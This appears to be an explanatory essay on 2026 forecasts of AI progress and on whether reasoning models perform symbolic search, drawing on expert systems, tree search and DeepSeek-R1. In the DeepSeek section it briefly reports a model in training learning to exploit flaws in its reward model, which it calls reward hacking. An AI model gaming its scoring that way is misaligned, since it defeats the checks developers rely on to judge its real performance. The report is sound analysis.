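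Cotra did better by following the trend. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March, after Opus 4.6 appeared, she thought this was much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, although the comparison is inexact because the tasks changed.

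Predictions that progress would hit a wall have a worse record where they were specific enough to check. Marcus made such claims in 2022, before GPT-4, and in 2024, before reasoning models. In November 2025 he called ChatGPT "a trillion dollar experiment that has failed" and wrote that scaling was largely played out. Over the following year, the longest measured time horizon rose about fivefold, and ARC-AGI-3 was released and mostly solved.

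Marcus has a better case on reliability. In December 2022 he made seven predictions about GPT-4, including that it would still invent facts, make foolish errors that were hard to foresee, and fall short of general intelligence. Those three were correct for GPT-4, and in 2025 he argued that every later model had the same faults. He also predicted that other programs could not reliably use GPT-4's output. That prediction now looks wrong, because models complete long software tasks by running one program after another. His seventh prediction was that scaling would be useful "only to a point". No result could contradict it, because he didn't say when, or at what level of ability, scaling would stop being useful.

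### Work that is hard to score

The most persuasive sceptics in 2026 accept that AI is still improving but dispute how wide a range of tasks the improvement covers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep rising quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with verifiable answers and open-ended ones.

METR's November update partly supports them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, however, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. Kinniment and colleagues found that models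 also improved on the hard-to-score tasks, so those abilities lag but have not stalled.

Results on paid work are similar. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. This means AI could not do most of this work, but progress along an S-shaped curve is also hard to see when success rates are below 5%. ARC-AGI-2 scores were also below 5% in May 2025.

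### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, has made the most quantitative case that headline measures overstate progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on work inside the two companies. A projection from capability-index scores estimated that the best models in September 2026 could complete tasks of up to 26.7 hours with 80% reliability. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When the estimates are matched to the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

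The 26.7 hours is a projection, not a METR measurement. METR's 27 hours is the horizon at 50% reliability, and horizons at 80% reliability are much shorter. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. At the same ratio, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to about five hours, still some 25 times OpenAI's internal figure.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between METR's tasks and office work. METR needs self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, whereas office tasks may depend on unwritten knowledge or have no solution. If 15% of the tasks that employees give a model are impossible, the model must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam responds to this objection and to two others, that the capability index is a poor basis for the projection and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Given his evidence, it is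 unsafe to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can replace three days of an employee's work. But OpenAI's internal horizon was still growing between June and October, though much more slowly than forecast.

Naam's other argument concerns diminishing returns. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the process by which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. One of his examples, also used in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), is OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If a power law connects the two, its exponent is about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens.

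That calculation depends heavily on which quantities are plotted. Experiments need chips, so if the chips available to each researcher had grown only 1.6-fold, the number of experiments could hardly have grown faster, however good the AI was. A count of experiments also gives a brilliant one the same weight as a useless one. The other axis measures token use, but researchers spend many of their tokens on writing code and analyzing results, which may be valuable without leading to more experiments.

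Capability has no natural unit, so the rise from 1 hour to 27 can accurately be drawn as a steep exponential or, on a logarithmic axis, as a straight line of slightly less than five doublings. As Ord observed about loss, a power law with a small exponent on one axis may correspond to large practical gains on another. Naam's case against a sudden explosion is therefore stronger than a case for a plateau would be, and he does not argue for a plateau. He expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

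### What panels of experts think

Critics often cite a survey in *Future of AI Research*, a report published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as people. This is good evidence that doubts about scaling were mainstream among researchers. However, the question concerned a distant goal, and someone could answer "very unlikely" while expecting rapid progress for years. The respondents also answered before most of the gains described above.

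A more recent assessment comes from Stanford's AI100 study, for which a panel reviews the field every five years. The third report appeared on 10 November 2026, from a 12-person panel led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford that included Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but concludes that it is running into limits on data and compute. As a result, the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and inference compute. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, adds that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more in the next phase.

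The panel's assessment partly supports a headline about scaling "running out of road", but the panel also calls the pace of development unprecedented and thinks that, if this pace continues, the next five years will be as surprising as the last. It found no sign of AI's economic effects in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, but those effects depend on how businesses use the models as well as on what the models can do.

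### How much of the rise came from scaling

Capabilities have not levelled off, but a company could have improved its models without making anything larger. Epoch AI warns that inference compute, reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all grew over the same few months in 2024, so their effects can't be separated on a chart of capability by date. Greenblatt noted in 2025 that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced steady gains but no very large jumps. At Anthropic, better algorithms seem to have contributed more than bigger training runs.

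An example from mathematics suggests that some recent gains come from using more computation at inference, when a model is run. According to the introduction to Naam's essay on agents, many people credit OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, to a large swarm of AI agents working in parallel. Naam thinks that adding agents mainly makes work faster, and that the gains on harder problems diminish quickly and may stop. If so, swarms will reach a limit unless the underlying models improve, and we can't tell from one proof how near that limit is.

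Some gains come from changing only the software that runs the neural network. The same GPT-6.2 Astra network scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one better suited to OpenAI's models.

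## What symbolic search and expert systems are

Some gains come only from the software around a network, which gives the critics some reason to credit control programs with recent progress. Their second, more specific premise is that reasoning models bring back the search and control of symbolic AI. People use "search" and "control" to mean several different things.

### The parts of a search

In the game of 24, a player receives four numbers and must combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. A program that searches for a solution has four parts:

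| Part | What it is | In this puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations that can arise | The numbers still available, at first 4, 9, 10, 13 |
| Operators | The permitted ways to turn one state into another | Replace two numbers with their sum, difference, product or quotient |
| Goal test | A check for whether a state is a solution | Only one number is left, and it is 24 |
| Strategy | A rule for choosing which state to expand next | Depth-first, best-first or another method |

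Expanding a state means applying the operators to it to produce its successors. One solution goes from 4, 9, 10, 13 to 4, 4, 10 (13 − 9 = 4), then to 4, 6 (10 − 4 = 6), and then to 24 (4 × 6 = 24).

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, gave a shorter definition in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They said that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions. They also proposed, as a hypothesis supported by experience, that machines and people use search when they solve problems with symbols.

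The possible states form a tree. Four numbers make six pairs, and each pair has up to six results, because the order matters in subtraction and division. The first step has 36 options, the second 18 and the last 6, which makes 3,888 complete sequences. A computer can try them all in a moment. But a tree with *B* branches at every state and a depth of *D* has *B*ᴰ endings, and in chess or mathematics that number soon exceeds what any computer can check. Most research on search has been about how to avoid checking most of the tree.

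### Three strategies

Depth-first search follows one sequence of steps to its end before trying another. If the program starts with 4 + 9 = 13, it has 10, 13 and 13 left. It might continue with 10 + 13 = 23 and 13 + 23 = 36, which fails the goal test. It then backs up one step, tries the other ways to combine 13 and 23, and backs up again when those fail. Nothing that starts with 4 + 9 can reach 24, so the program checks all 108 endings below that step before it tries a different start.

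Best-first search expands the most promising state found so far, wherever it is in the tree, so it needs a way to score states. A simple score for this puzzle is the share of a state's numbers that divide evenly into 24. After one step, three states tie for the best score: 1, 4, 13; 4, 4, 10; and 3, 4, 9. Suppose the program takes them in that order. The state 1, 4, 13 leads to 4, 12, which has a perfect score but can't make 24. The program then returns to 4, 4, 10, finds 4, 6 and multiplies them to get 24. It has expanded only five states, even with one dead end.

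A score like this is a heuristic. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter about an early medical program, explains the idea with a three-dial safe. Trying every combination is sure to open the safe, while listening for the tumblers is much faster but may not work.

Monte Carlo tree search estimates how promising a state is by playing on from it at random. It repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the top of the tree, follow the most attractive branches to a state that still has untried operators.
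2. Apply one of those operators to add a new state to the tree.
3. Make random moves from the new state to the end of the puzzle.
4. Record the success or failure for every state on the path.

The most attractive branch is usually the one with the highest value of

*w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

where *w* is the number of successes in *n* trials of that branch, *N* is the number of trials of all the branches at that point, and *c* sets how strongly the program favors branches it has seldom tried. Suppose one branch has succeeded twice in 100 trials and the only other branch has failed in all 10 of its trials. If *c* is 1, their values are 0.24 and 0.69, so the program gives the neglected branch another try. The method is a poor fit for the game of 24, since random moves from even a good state like 4, 4, 10 succeed only 2 times in 108. It does better in board games, where every finished game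 has a result to learn from.

A language model can supply both the moves and the scores in a search. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to propose next steps in the game of 24 and to rate whether each resulting state could still reach the goal. An ordinary program kept only the five best states at each level. This method solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, whereas GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out a single chain of thought. About 60% of those single chains went wrong at the first step, and GPT-4 had no way to go back. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) also treats the puzzle as a tree of states, but its strategy can stop as soon as it reaches 24.

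### How an expert system works

An expert system applies rules obtained from specialists to the facts of a particular case. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 or XCON to check customers' orders for its VAX computers and work out how to fit the parts together. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes the system's main components. The rules, which numbered 772 at that time, stay the same from one order to the next. A working memory holds the facts about the current order and the partly finished layout. An inference engine, a general program that contains no knowledge of computers, applies the rules to the working memory.

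Each rule has conditions and actions. One of them, slightly simplified, applies when the current task is to distribute disk drives, a single-port drive has no place yet, no dual-port drives are waiting, and a suitable connection has room. Its action is to assign the drive to that connection. The engine finds all the rules whose conditions match the working memory, picks one, carries out its actions and starts again. In a trial of 50 orders with about 90 components each, XCON applied an average of 1,056 rules per order.

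Several rules often match at once, so the engine needs a way to choose one. According to McDermott, if one rule matches all the facts that another does and some further ones, XCON uses the more specific rule, on the assumption that it was written for that special case. XCON also does everything it can within one subtask before moving to the next. In many of the remaining cases the choice makes no difference, for example when two identical drives are waiting.

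XCON reasons from facts to conclusions, which is called forward chaining. Given the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", a forward-chaining engine starts from the fact A and derives B, then C. A backward-chaining engine starts from the question of whether C is true, works back through B to A, and checks for evidence of A.

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, mainly worked backward from a goal, such as identifying an organism. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) gives one of MYCIN's roughly 200 rules: if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the digestive tract, then there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that the organism is *Bacteroides*. To identify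 an organism, MYCIN retrieved every rule that bore on its identity and checked the conditions. If it couldn't settle a condition, it made that condition a new goal and looked up more rules or asked the physician.

Certainty values also pass along the chain. Suppose the rule's first two conditions are certain and the physician gives the point of entry a certainty of 0.6. The engine takes the lowest of the three values, 0.6, and multiplies it by 0.7, so the rule supports *Bacteroides* with a strength of 0.42. Because most conclusions are uncertain, MYCIN normally applies every relevant rule and combines the evidence for and against each organism. Rules about rules, called meta-rules, can change the order in which the engine applies the other rules or make it skip some of them.

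### Written by hand, with little search

People wrote all this knowledge down rule by rule. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that it was useless to ask physicians for everything they knew. Instead, the programmers discussed difficult cases with them, asked them to justify each decision, and turned the answers into rules. McDermott spent five or six days learning how to configure a VAX and read two manuals several times, then wrote a first version that made many mistakes. When experts pointed out a mistake, he found the faulty rule and corrected it or split it in two. Developers of a neural network don't write its knowledge down this way, because training sets its parameters.

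Expert rules greatly reduced the need for search. At nearly every step, XCON's rules identified a move that would lead to an acceptable layout, so the program seldom had to undo a move. A typical order took a single path of about 800 states. The exception was arranging modules along one of the computer's data channels, where XCON sometimes tried several sequences, but more than two rarely failed. MYCIN did search, since backward chaining is a depth-first search through a tree of goals, but no goal had more than about 30 relevant rules.

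Other expert systems searched much more. DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules, was built around a large search through possible structures, as Newell wrote in the foreword to a book on MYCIN. *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982) starts with the simplest design, which requires few enough possible solutions to search them all, and then describes how to handle harder problems.

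"Expert system" therefore describes where a program's knowledge comes from and how the program stores it, while "search" describes a procedure. Knowledge and search can replace each other. Newell and Simon noted that chess programs of the time might examine a million branches, while grandmasters seldom considered more than a hundred, because a master recognizes about 50,000 patterns and knows how to respond to them. They concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence.

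Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* recounts *The Bitter Lesson*, a well-known 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that programs that use more computing power for "search and learning" keep outperforming programs that contain people's insights. On this view, search is a way of scaling, so evidence that reasoning models search would not count against scaling, whereas evidence that they depend on hand-written rules would.

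### Five criteria

There is no agreed definition of when a system incorporates symbolic search, but five features of an ordinary search program can serve as criteria.

A program may keep explicit discrete states, such as the list 4, 4, 10, which it can store, compare and return to. It is unclear whether text counts as such a state, for example when a chain of thought includes the words "that leaves 4, 4 and 10". Text is made of discrete tokens, but the network also carries information in unlabeled internal numbers, and the words may leave out part of what determines the next step. If any text counts as a state, every language model that writes out its reasoning meets this criterion.

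A symbolic search may have stated rules that determine which states can follow from each state. Whether it has them affects which errors are possible. A program that generates moves by arithmetic can't get from 13 − 9 to 5, but a network that proposes the next line can write anything. In *Tree of Thoughts*, GPT-4 proposed the moves, so the system had a symbolic search strategy but no reliable rules for generating moves.

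A separate control program may decide what to try next, what to keep and what to discard. This criterion is the most relevant to the old dispute between Marcus and LeCun, because it distinguishes search that people programmed from search that a network learned. It's also the easiest to check by reading the code. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the control algorithm in methods like *Tree of Thoughts* as external to the language model, and Yao and colleagues could switch strategies without retraining GPT-4.

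An exact test of success lets a system recognize a correct answer and reject a wrong one. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 chains of thought for each game, and choosing the most common answer solved 9% of the games. At least one of the 100 answers was correct in 49% of the games, so a program that checked the arithmetic could have solved all of those. But requiring an exact test would exclude some classic symbolic programs. MYCIN had no way to check its diagnoses, and McDermott wrote that no simple test could show whether a configuration was complete. The timing of the test also matters, because developers use exact tests to train reasoning models, but a finished model may have to answer without one.

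Finally, a search may guarantee coverage, meaning that it will find a solution if one exists. If a depth-first program tries all 3,888 sequences without success, the puzzle is impossible. A program that keeps only five states at each level can't establish this, because it may have discarded the solution. Coverage matters when someone needs to know that no answer exists, for example that a design has no dangerous fault. But it is too strict a requirement for defining symbolic search. Newell and Simon pointed out that researchers could seldom prove coverage for best-first search, and that insisting on it had held back work on theorem proving.

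### Applying the criteria

Stockfish, which Scientific American calls the best chess program, uses a neural network to estimate how good a position is and ordinary code to explore a symbolic tree of legal moves. The full tree for Go was far too large to explore, so AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a leading Go player, combined Monte Carlo tree search with networks that picked out promising moves. The table compares these two programs with three less obvious cases, each illustrated with the game of 24.

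| System | Explicit states | Stated rules for successors | Separate control program | Exact test of success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for finished games | No |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for finished games | No |
| Majority vote over sampled answers | No | No | Yes, but it only counts votes | No | No |
| Model that calls a calculator | No | Only for the arithmetic | No, the model decides what to do next | No | No |
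| Person working on paper | Yes, on the page | Yes, but people make slips | No | Yes | Only if the person is systematic |

None of the five systems meets every criterion. If a separate control program is enough, a majority vote counts as symbolic search, although it never explores alternatives within a line of reasoning. If explicit states are enough, the person counts but the vote doesn't. Only Stockfish and AlphaGo have states, rules and a control program, and requiring all three is probably closest to what most researchers mean by symbolic search.

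A system can use symbols without searching. A calculator, for example, follows exact rules to work out one result and has no alternatives to choose among. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) similarly holds that having symbols as input and output does not make a language model neurosymbolic, but a system that also runs the code the model writes can be. A model with a calculator could therefore support the claim that symbolic tools have returned, but not that search has.

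A person solving a problem on paper is the hardest case for the critics. Newell and Simon would have called this symbolic search, and they based some of their ideas on recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. But the search is controlled by a brain, which is a network of neurons that learned from experience. If working on paper makes a person a symbolic system, the label is compatible with everything that neural network enthusiasts believe.

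### Weak and strong readings

On a weak reading, the claim that reasoning models use symbolic search means that they write out intermediate steps, consider alternatives and sometimes abandon a line of reasoning that fails. This reading counts the text as an explicit state, regardless of where the control comes from. Marcus's remark that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid" fits this reading, as does the description of neuro-symbolic AI as a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026).

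On a strong reading, the claim that reasoning models use symbolic search means that they contain or run a search procedure that people programmed, with explicit states, stated rules for successors and a control program separate from the network. Also requiring an exact test and a guarantee of coverage would make the claim stronger, but it would rule out AlphaGo. d'Avila Garcez assumes, for the sake of argument, a "GPT-Go" in which a tree search like AlphaGo's guides the chain of thought. He says that very little is known about how these models improved.

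The weak reading is much easier to establish, but it does little to support the critics' conclusion, because a network could have learned to try alternatives through scaled-up reinforcement learning. If the strong reading is right, part of the credit would belong to hand-written code, which companies could improve without buying more chips. Someone would still have to show how much the code contributed, since the same search program gets better results when a better network proposes the moves.

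Some designs fall between the two readings. A developer could use a search program to produce worked solutions, train a model to imitate them, and then remove the program. People would have written the search program used to train the model, but only a neural network would run when the model answered a question.

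## Search inside reasoning models

OpenAI kept the full chains of thought of its first reasoning models private and published little about how the models worked. Outsiders had to guess whether a search program helped produce the answers or one network wrote everything.

### Early guesses about o1 and o3

The best-known guess came from Chollet in December 2024, after OpenAI let ARC Prize, the organization behind his puzzle tests, test an early version of o3 on the original ARC-AGI. The model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. GPT-4o had scored 5%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet suggested, while acknowledging that he was speculating, that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, presumably guided by an evaluator model, in a way "perhaps not too dissimilar to AlphaZero-style Monte-Carlo tree search". AlphaZero,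 a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

Chollet also said such a system would differ in two ways from the search through computer programs he had long recommended. First, a chain of thought consists of instructions in everyday language, so o3 could not run it to see whether it worked, and another model would have to judge it. Second, he believed o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labeled.

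He based his argument partly on the amount of text o3 produced. A single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens, which he attributed to a search along an enormous number of paths. ARC Prize's figures suggest a simpler explanation, that the expensive run produced more text because it made more attempts. o3 attempted each puzzle 6 times in the cheap run and 1,024 times in the expensive one, and on the 100 private puzzles it used about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both. There is no sign that any one attempt explored a larger tree in the expensive run, though each attempt could still have included a small search.

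However, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote on X the day the company announced o3 that o1 was "just an LLM trained with RL" and that o3 came from scaling up reinforcement learning further, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind called combining search with current reinforcement learning a "dead end". Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI had already argued, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, that o1 simply wrote one very long chain of thought.

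The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thought o1 probably used reinforcement learning similar to AlphaGo's, according to the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Subbarao Kambhampati* (2025). This is a guess about training, so it could be right even if no search program runs when o1 answers.

McAleese was in a position to know, but his post was only a few words long. In it, he didn't say whether OpenAI used a search program to prepare training data or how o3 chose among its 1,024 attempts. Outsiders needed a comparable model whose developer had published the method, and they got one a month later.

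### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

DeepSeek tried to build search into its reasoning model and gave up. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two failed approaches.

One method the researchers tried was a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit flaws in the second network's scoring, a problem called reward hacking. Retraining the second network to fix this would have taken more compute and made the procedure more complicated.

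The other approach was Monte Carlo tree search, which they took from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. They had the model divide its answers into marked steps, so that a program could treat each step as a move. A second network, called a value model, guided the search by estimating how promising each partial answer was. They then trained both networks on the answers the search found, and planned to repeat the cycle with the improved networks.

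Tree search works in Go partly because the rules limit the possible moves. Text has far more possible continuations, so DeepSeek capped how far the search could extend each state, and the search sometimes got stuck on answers that were better only than similar ones. The value model was also hard to train, and a poor one misdirected the search. DeepSeek concluded that tree search could improve answers when a good value model already existed, but that they couldn't use it to keep improving the model.

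DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of R1, on much simpler scores, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and answer in the right format. Neither score rewarded the model for revising its reasoning, but during training it began to check its work and try alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. This also went against Chollet's view that such a model needed reasoning examples from human experts, although DeepSeek did add thousands of examples when it trained R1, whose output is more readable.

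R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 without tree search, against 79.2% for o1. A hidden tree search therefore isn't needed to explain o1's performance, though OpenAI may still have used one.

R1's advantage also doesn't come simply from producing more text. When GPT-4o answered each AIME problem 64 times and a program took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Guo and colleagues explain that separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas in a single long chain of thought the model can correct an earlier mistake. Even so, taking the most common of R1's own answers raised its score from 79.8% to 86.7%, so a simple program outside the model still helped.

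Reinforcement learning works without examples from o1. DeepSeek repeated its experiment with a mathematics model released before o1, and the trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the standard version. The web pages in R1's pretraining data did include many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the experiment doesn't show how much R1 learned from them. But those answers can have contained little of o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI kept it private.

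DeepSeek's researchers said their failure with tree search did not prove that it can't work. *DeepSearch* (2025) put Monte Carlo tree search back into reinforcement learning. Its program cuts the reasoning into pieces of 256 tokens, treats each piece as one move, and follows a line of reasoning for up to about 64 moves. A piece might contain half a thought or several, so these moves are far less clearly defined than moves in a game.

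### Learning to search from text

A developer can also teach a network to search by training it to imitate a search program. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues did this in *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) with Countdown, a version of the game of 24 in which the target can be any number. They ran twelve hand-written search strategies on 500,000 puzzles and recorded the searches as text, including the dead ends. Only 57% of these records ended in a solution. They then trained one small network on the records and another on perfect solutions to all the puzzles.

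The network trained on the searches solved 51% of new puzzles, compared with 26% for the one trained only on perfect solutions. The first network had been trained on far fewer correct solutions, but it had learned what to do after a mistake. It did slightly worse on average than the programs it imitated, partly because it had to do the arithmetic itself. After further training on its own successes, it solved about 36% of a set of puzzles the programs had failed on, and about 4% of a harder set that none of the twelve strategies could solve.

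*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly an argument and a research plan, extends this idea to mathematics under the name Meta Chain-of-Thought. Textbook solutions omit most of the work that produced them, so a model trained on them has to produce the key idea at once, whereas a mathematician may have found it only after several failures. Xiang and colleagues propose using search programs to generate records of that missing work, training models on those records, and then applying reinforcement learning. They compare this with ordinary chain-of-thought training and point to behavior in leading models that resembles search, but this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

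The Countdown comparison favored the network that searched, which could try many combinations in one long answer while the other network had to be right the first time. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of network the same inference compute. One learned from records of a depth-first search and wrote a single long search. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many short attempts, and it solved a puzzle if any attempt was correct.

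With equal compute, the searching network did worse on Countdown but better on hard Sudoku puzzles. The researchers suspected that the depth of the search tree explained the difference. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes only three steps, so starting again loses little work, whereas a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells, so starting again loses a lot of good work. They tested this by joining two Countdown puzzles that had to be solved in order. The searching network's disadvantage shrank, and in some cases became an advantage.

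On Countdown, the searching network got no better as Qin and colleagues increased its size from 3 million to 144 million parameters, while the other network improved. The depth-first program had solved only 57% of the puzzles, and a network that copies it faithfully also copies its failures. Reinforcement learning then raised the searching network's success rate to nearly 70% without new puzzles, and its searches became less like the program's. Imitating the hand-written search gave the network a useful start but held it back until training rewarded correct answers instead.

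### A program and a model on the same puzzle

The goal of one puzzle in Qin and colleagues' training data is to make 16 from the numbers 96, 11, 78 and 22. The table shows the depth-first program's search beside an invented example of a chain of thought that a reasoning model might write.

| Stage | Depth-first program | Invented chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 96 − 78 = 18, leaving 11, 22, 18 | "96 − 78 is 18, which is close." |
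| Dead end | 22 − 11 = 11, leaving 18, 11. Tries 18 − 11 = 7 and 18 + 11 = 29 | "22 − 11 is 11, and 18 − 11 is only 7. That won't work." |
| Going back | Returns to 11, 22, 18 | "Wait, from 18 I only need to take away 2." |
| Another dead end | 18 − 11 = 7, leaving 22, 7. Tries 22 − 7 = 15 and 22 + 7 = 29 | |
| Solution | Returns to 11, 22, 18. Then 22 / 11 = 2 and 18 − 2 = 16, which equals the target | "22 / 11 is 2, and 18 − 2 is 16. I used every number once." |

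Both columns contain a proposal, a failure, a return to an earlier point and a test of the result. The chain of thought is shorter because it works backward from the target. Once it has 18, it searches for a way to make 2, much as MYCIN searched for evidence that would support a conclusion. The depth-first program tries its options in order and reaches 2 without having set it as a goal.

Several parts of the program's search are missing from the chain of thought. The program writes down all the remaining numbers at every point and labels each state so that it can return to it. It follows a fixed order, so it is always clear which options remain. Its arithmetic is exact, and it tests the result with a line of code. The model's arithmetic may contain errors, and its check is more text, which might also be wrong.

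A chain of thought can contain the labels and lists without being a program. The Stream of Search network wrote its searches in almost the same format as the left-hand column, but it made about two arithmetic mistakes per search, and 0.8% of the states it listed were wrong. If a passage had no mistakes, a reader could not tell whether the network or the program had written it. The appearance of the text is therefore poor evidence of what controls the search.

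Reasoning models also explore without the program's fixed order. R1 solved 90.0% of AIME problems at least once in 64 attempts, about ten points higher than its score with one attempt, so whether it found the right approach depended partly on luck. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested R1 on a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. R1 came close to human performance but spent more attempts than people or o1 on new combinations that failed.

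### Which models learn to search

If reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally, some models should learn to search much more easily than others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Meta's Llama about 30%. Even before this training, Qwen more often checked its results, gave up on failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backward from the target.

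The researchers then trained Llama on 1,000 examples of these habits before starting reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. It did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholder text didn't help, so Llama needed to learn how to respond to mistakes, not just have more room to write.

Those examples came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, rather than from a search program. In another experiment, the researchers took mathematical web pages that showed the same habits, used a language model to rewrite them as questions, reasoning and answers, and gave Llama extra pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. This also let Llama match Qwen, while a control version trained on pages without the habits improved little. Ordinary human writing therefore contains enough checking and backtracking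 to teach the basics, though Gandhi and colleagues found that both are rare even in collections of mathematical text.

Model size also mattered. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of these habits than the 3-billion one, but it still seldom backtracked. DeepSeek at first made no progress on AIME with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, whose answers grew longer and more repetitive. It succeeded only with models of 32 billion or more. The later experiment with the mathematics model shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can improve if its pretraining suits the task. A large pretrained model therefore helps in learning to search, but no fixed size is required.

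### Search without words

A latent reasoning model can do extra computation without writing anything, by passing its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied one with 3.5 billion parameters on 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Researchers can stop this model after any pass and read the answer it would give, so Cui and Ye recorded the probability of each option over 30 passes.

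The options started with roughly even probabilities, and then one became the most likely. In 32% of instances, the model gave one option the highest probability for at least three passes in a row, switched to another for at least three, and ended on the new one. The researchers call this backtracking. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, the model first ranked "fish" highest and then changed to "echinoderm", the correct answer.

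Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher in instances with backtracking than in those without, and that 52% of the switches led to the correct answer. The 34% is probably a relative increase, which would put accuracy without backtracking at about 39%. An increase of 34 percentage points would put it at 18%, worse than guessing among four options. The researchers did not prevent the model from switching to see whether its accuracy fell. The questions on which it switched may have differed from the others in some way that also affected accuracy.

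The model also settled faster on easier questions. The study's summary gives a 54% reduction in exploration when the wrong options were implausible, but in the detailed results the harder versions took 54% more passes, which means the easier versions took about 35% fewer. When none of the options was correct, the model remained uncertain through all 30 passes.

In 72% of switches, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which is further evidence that the switches follow a pattern. Cui and Ye compare this with a 25% chance level. A third is a fairer baseline because there are only three wrong options, but the result is still well above it.

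"Search" may be too strong a word for this. The question supplied all four options, so the model didn't have to generate any states, and one option could also overtake another as evidence gradually accumulates. Still, the study shows that a network can switch from one answer to another without writing any text and without an external program directing it. If ordinary reasoning models do something similar, their chains of thought will omit some of the computation.

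### Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

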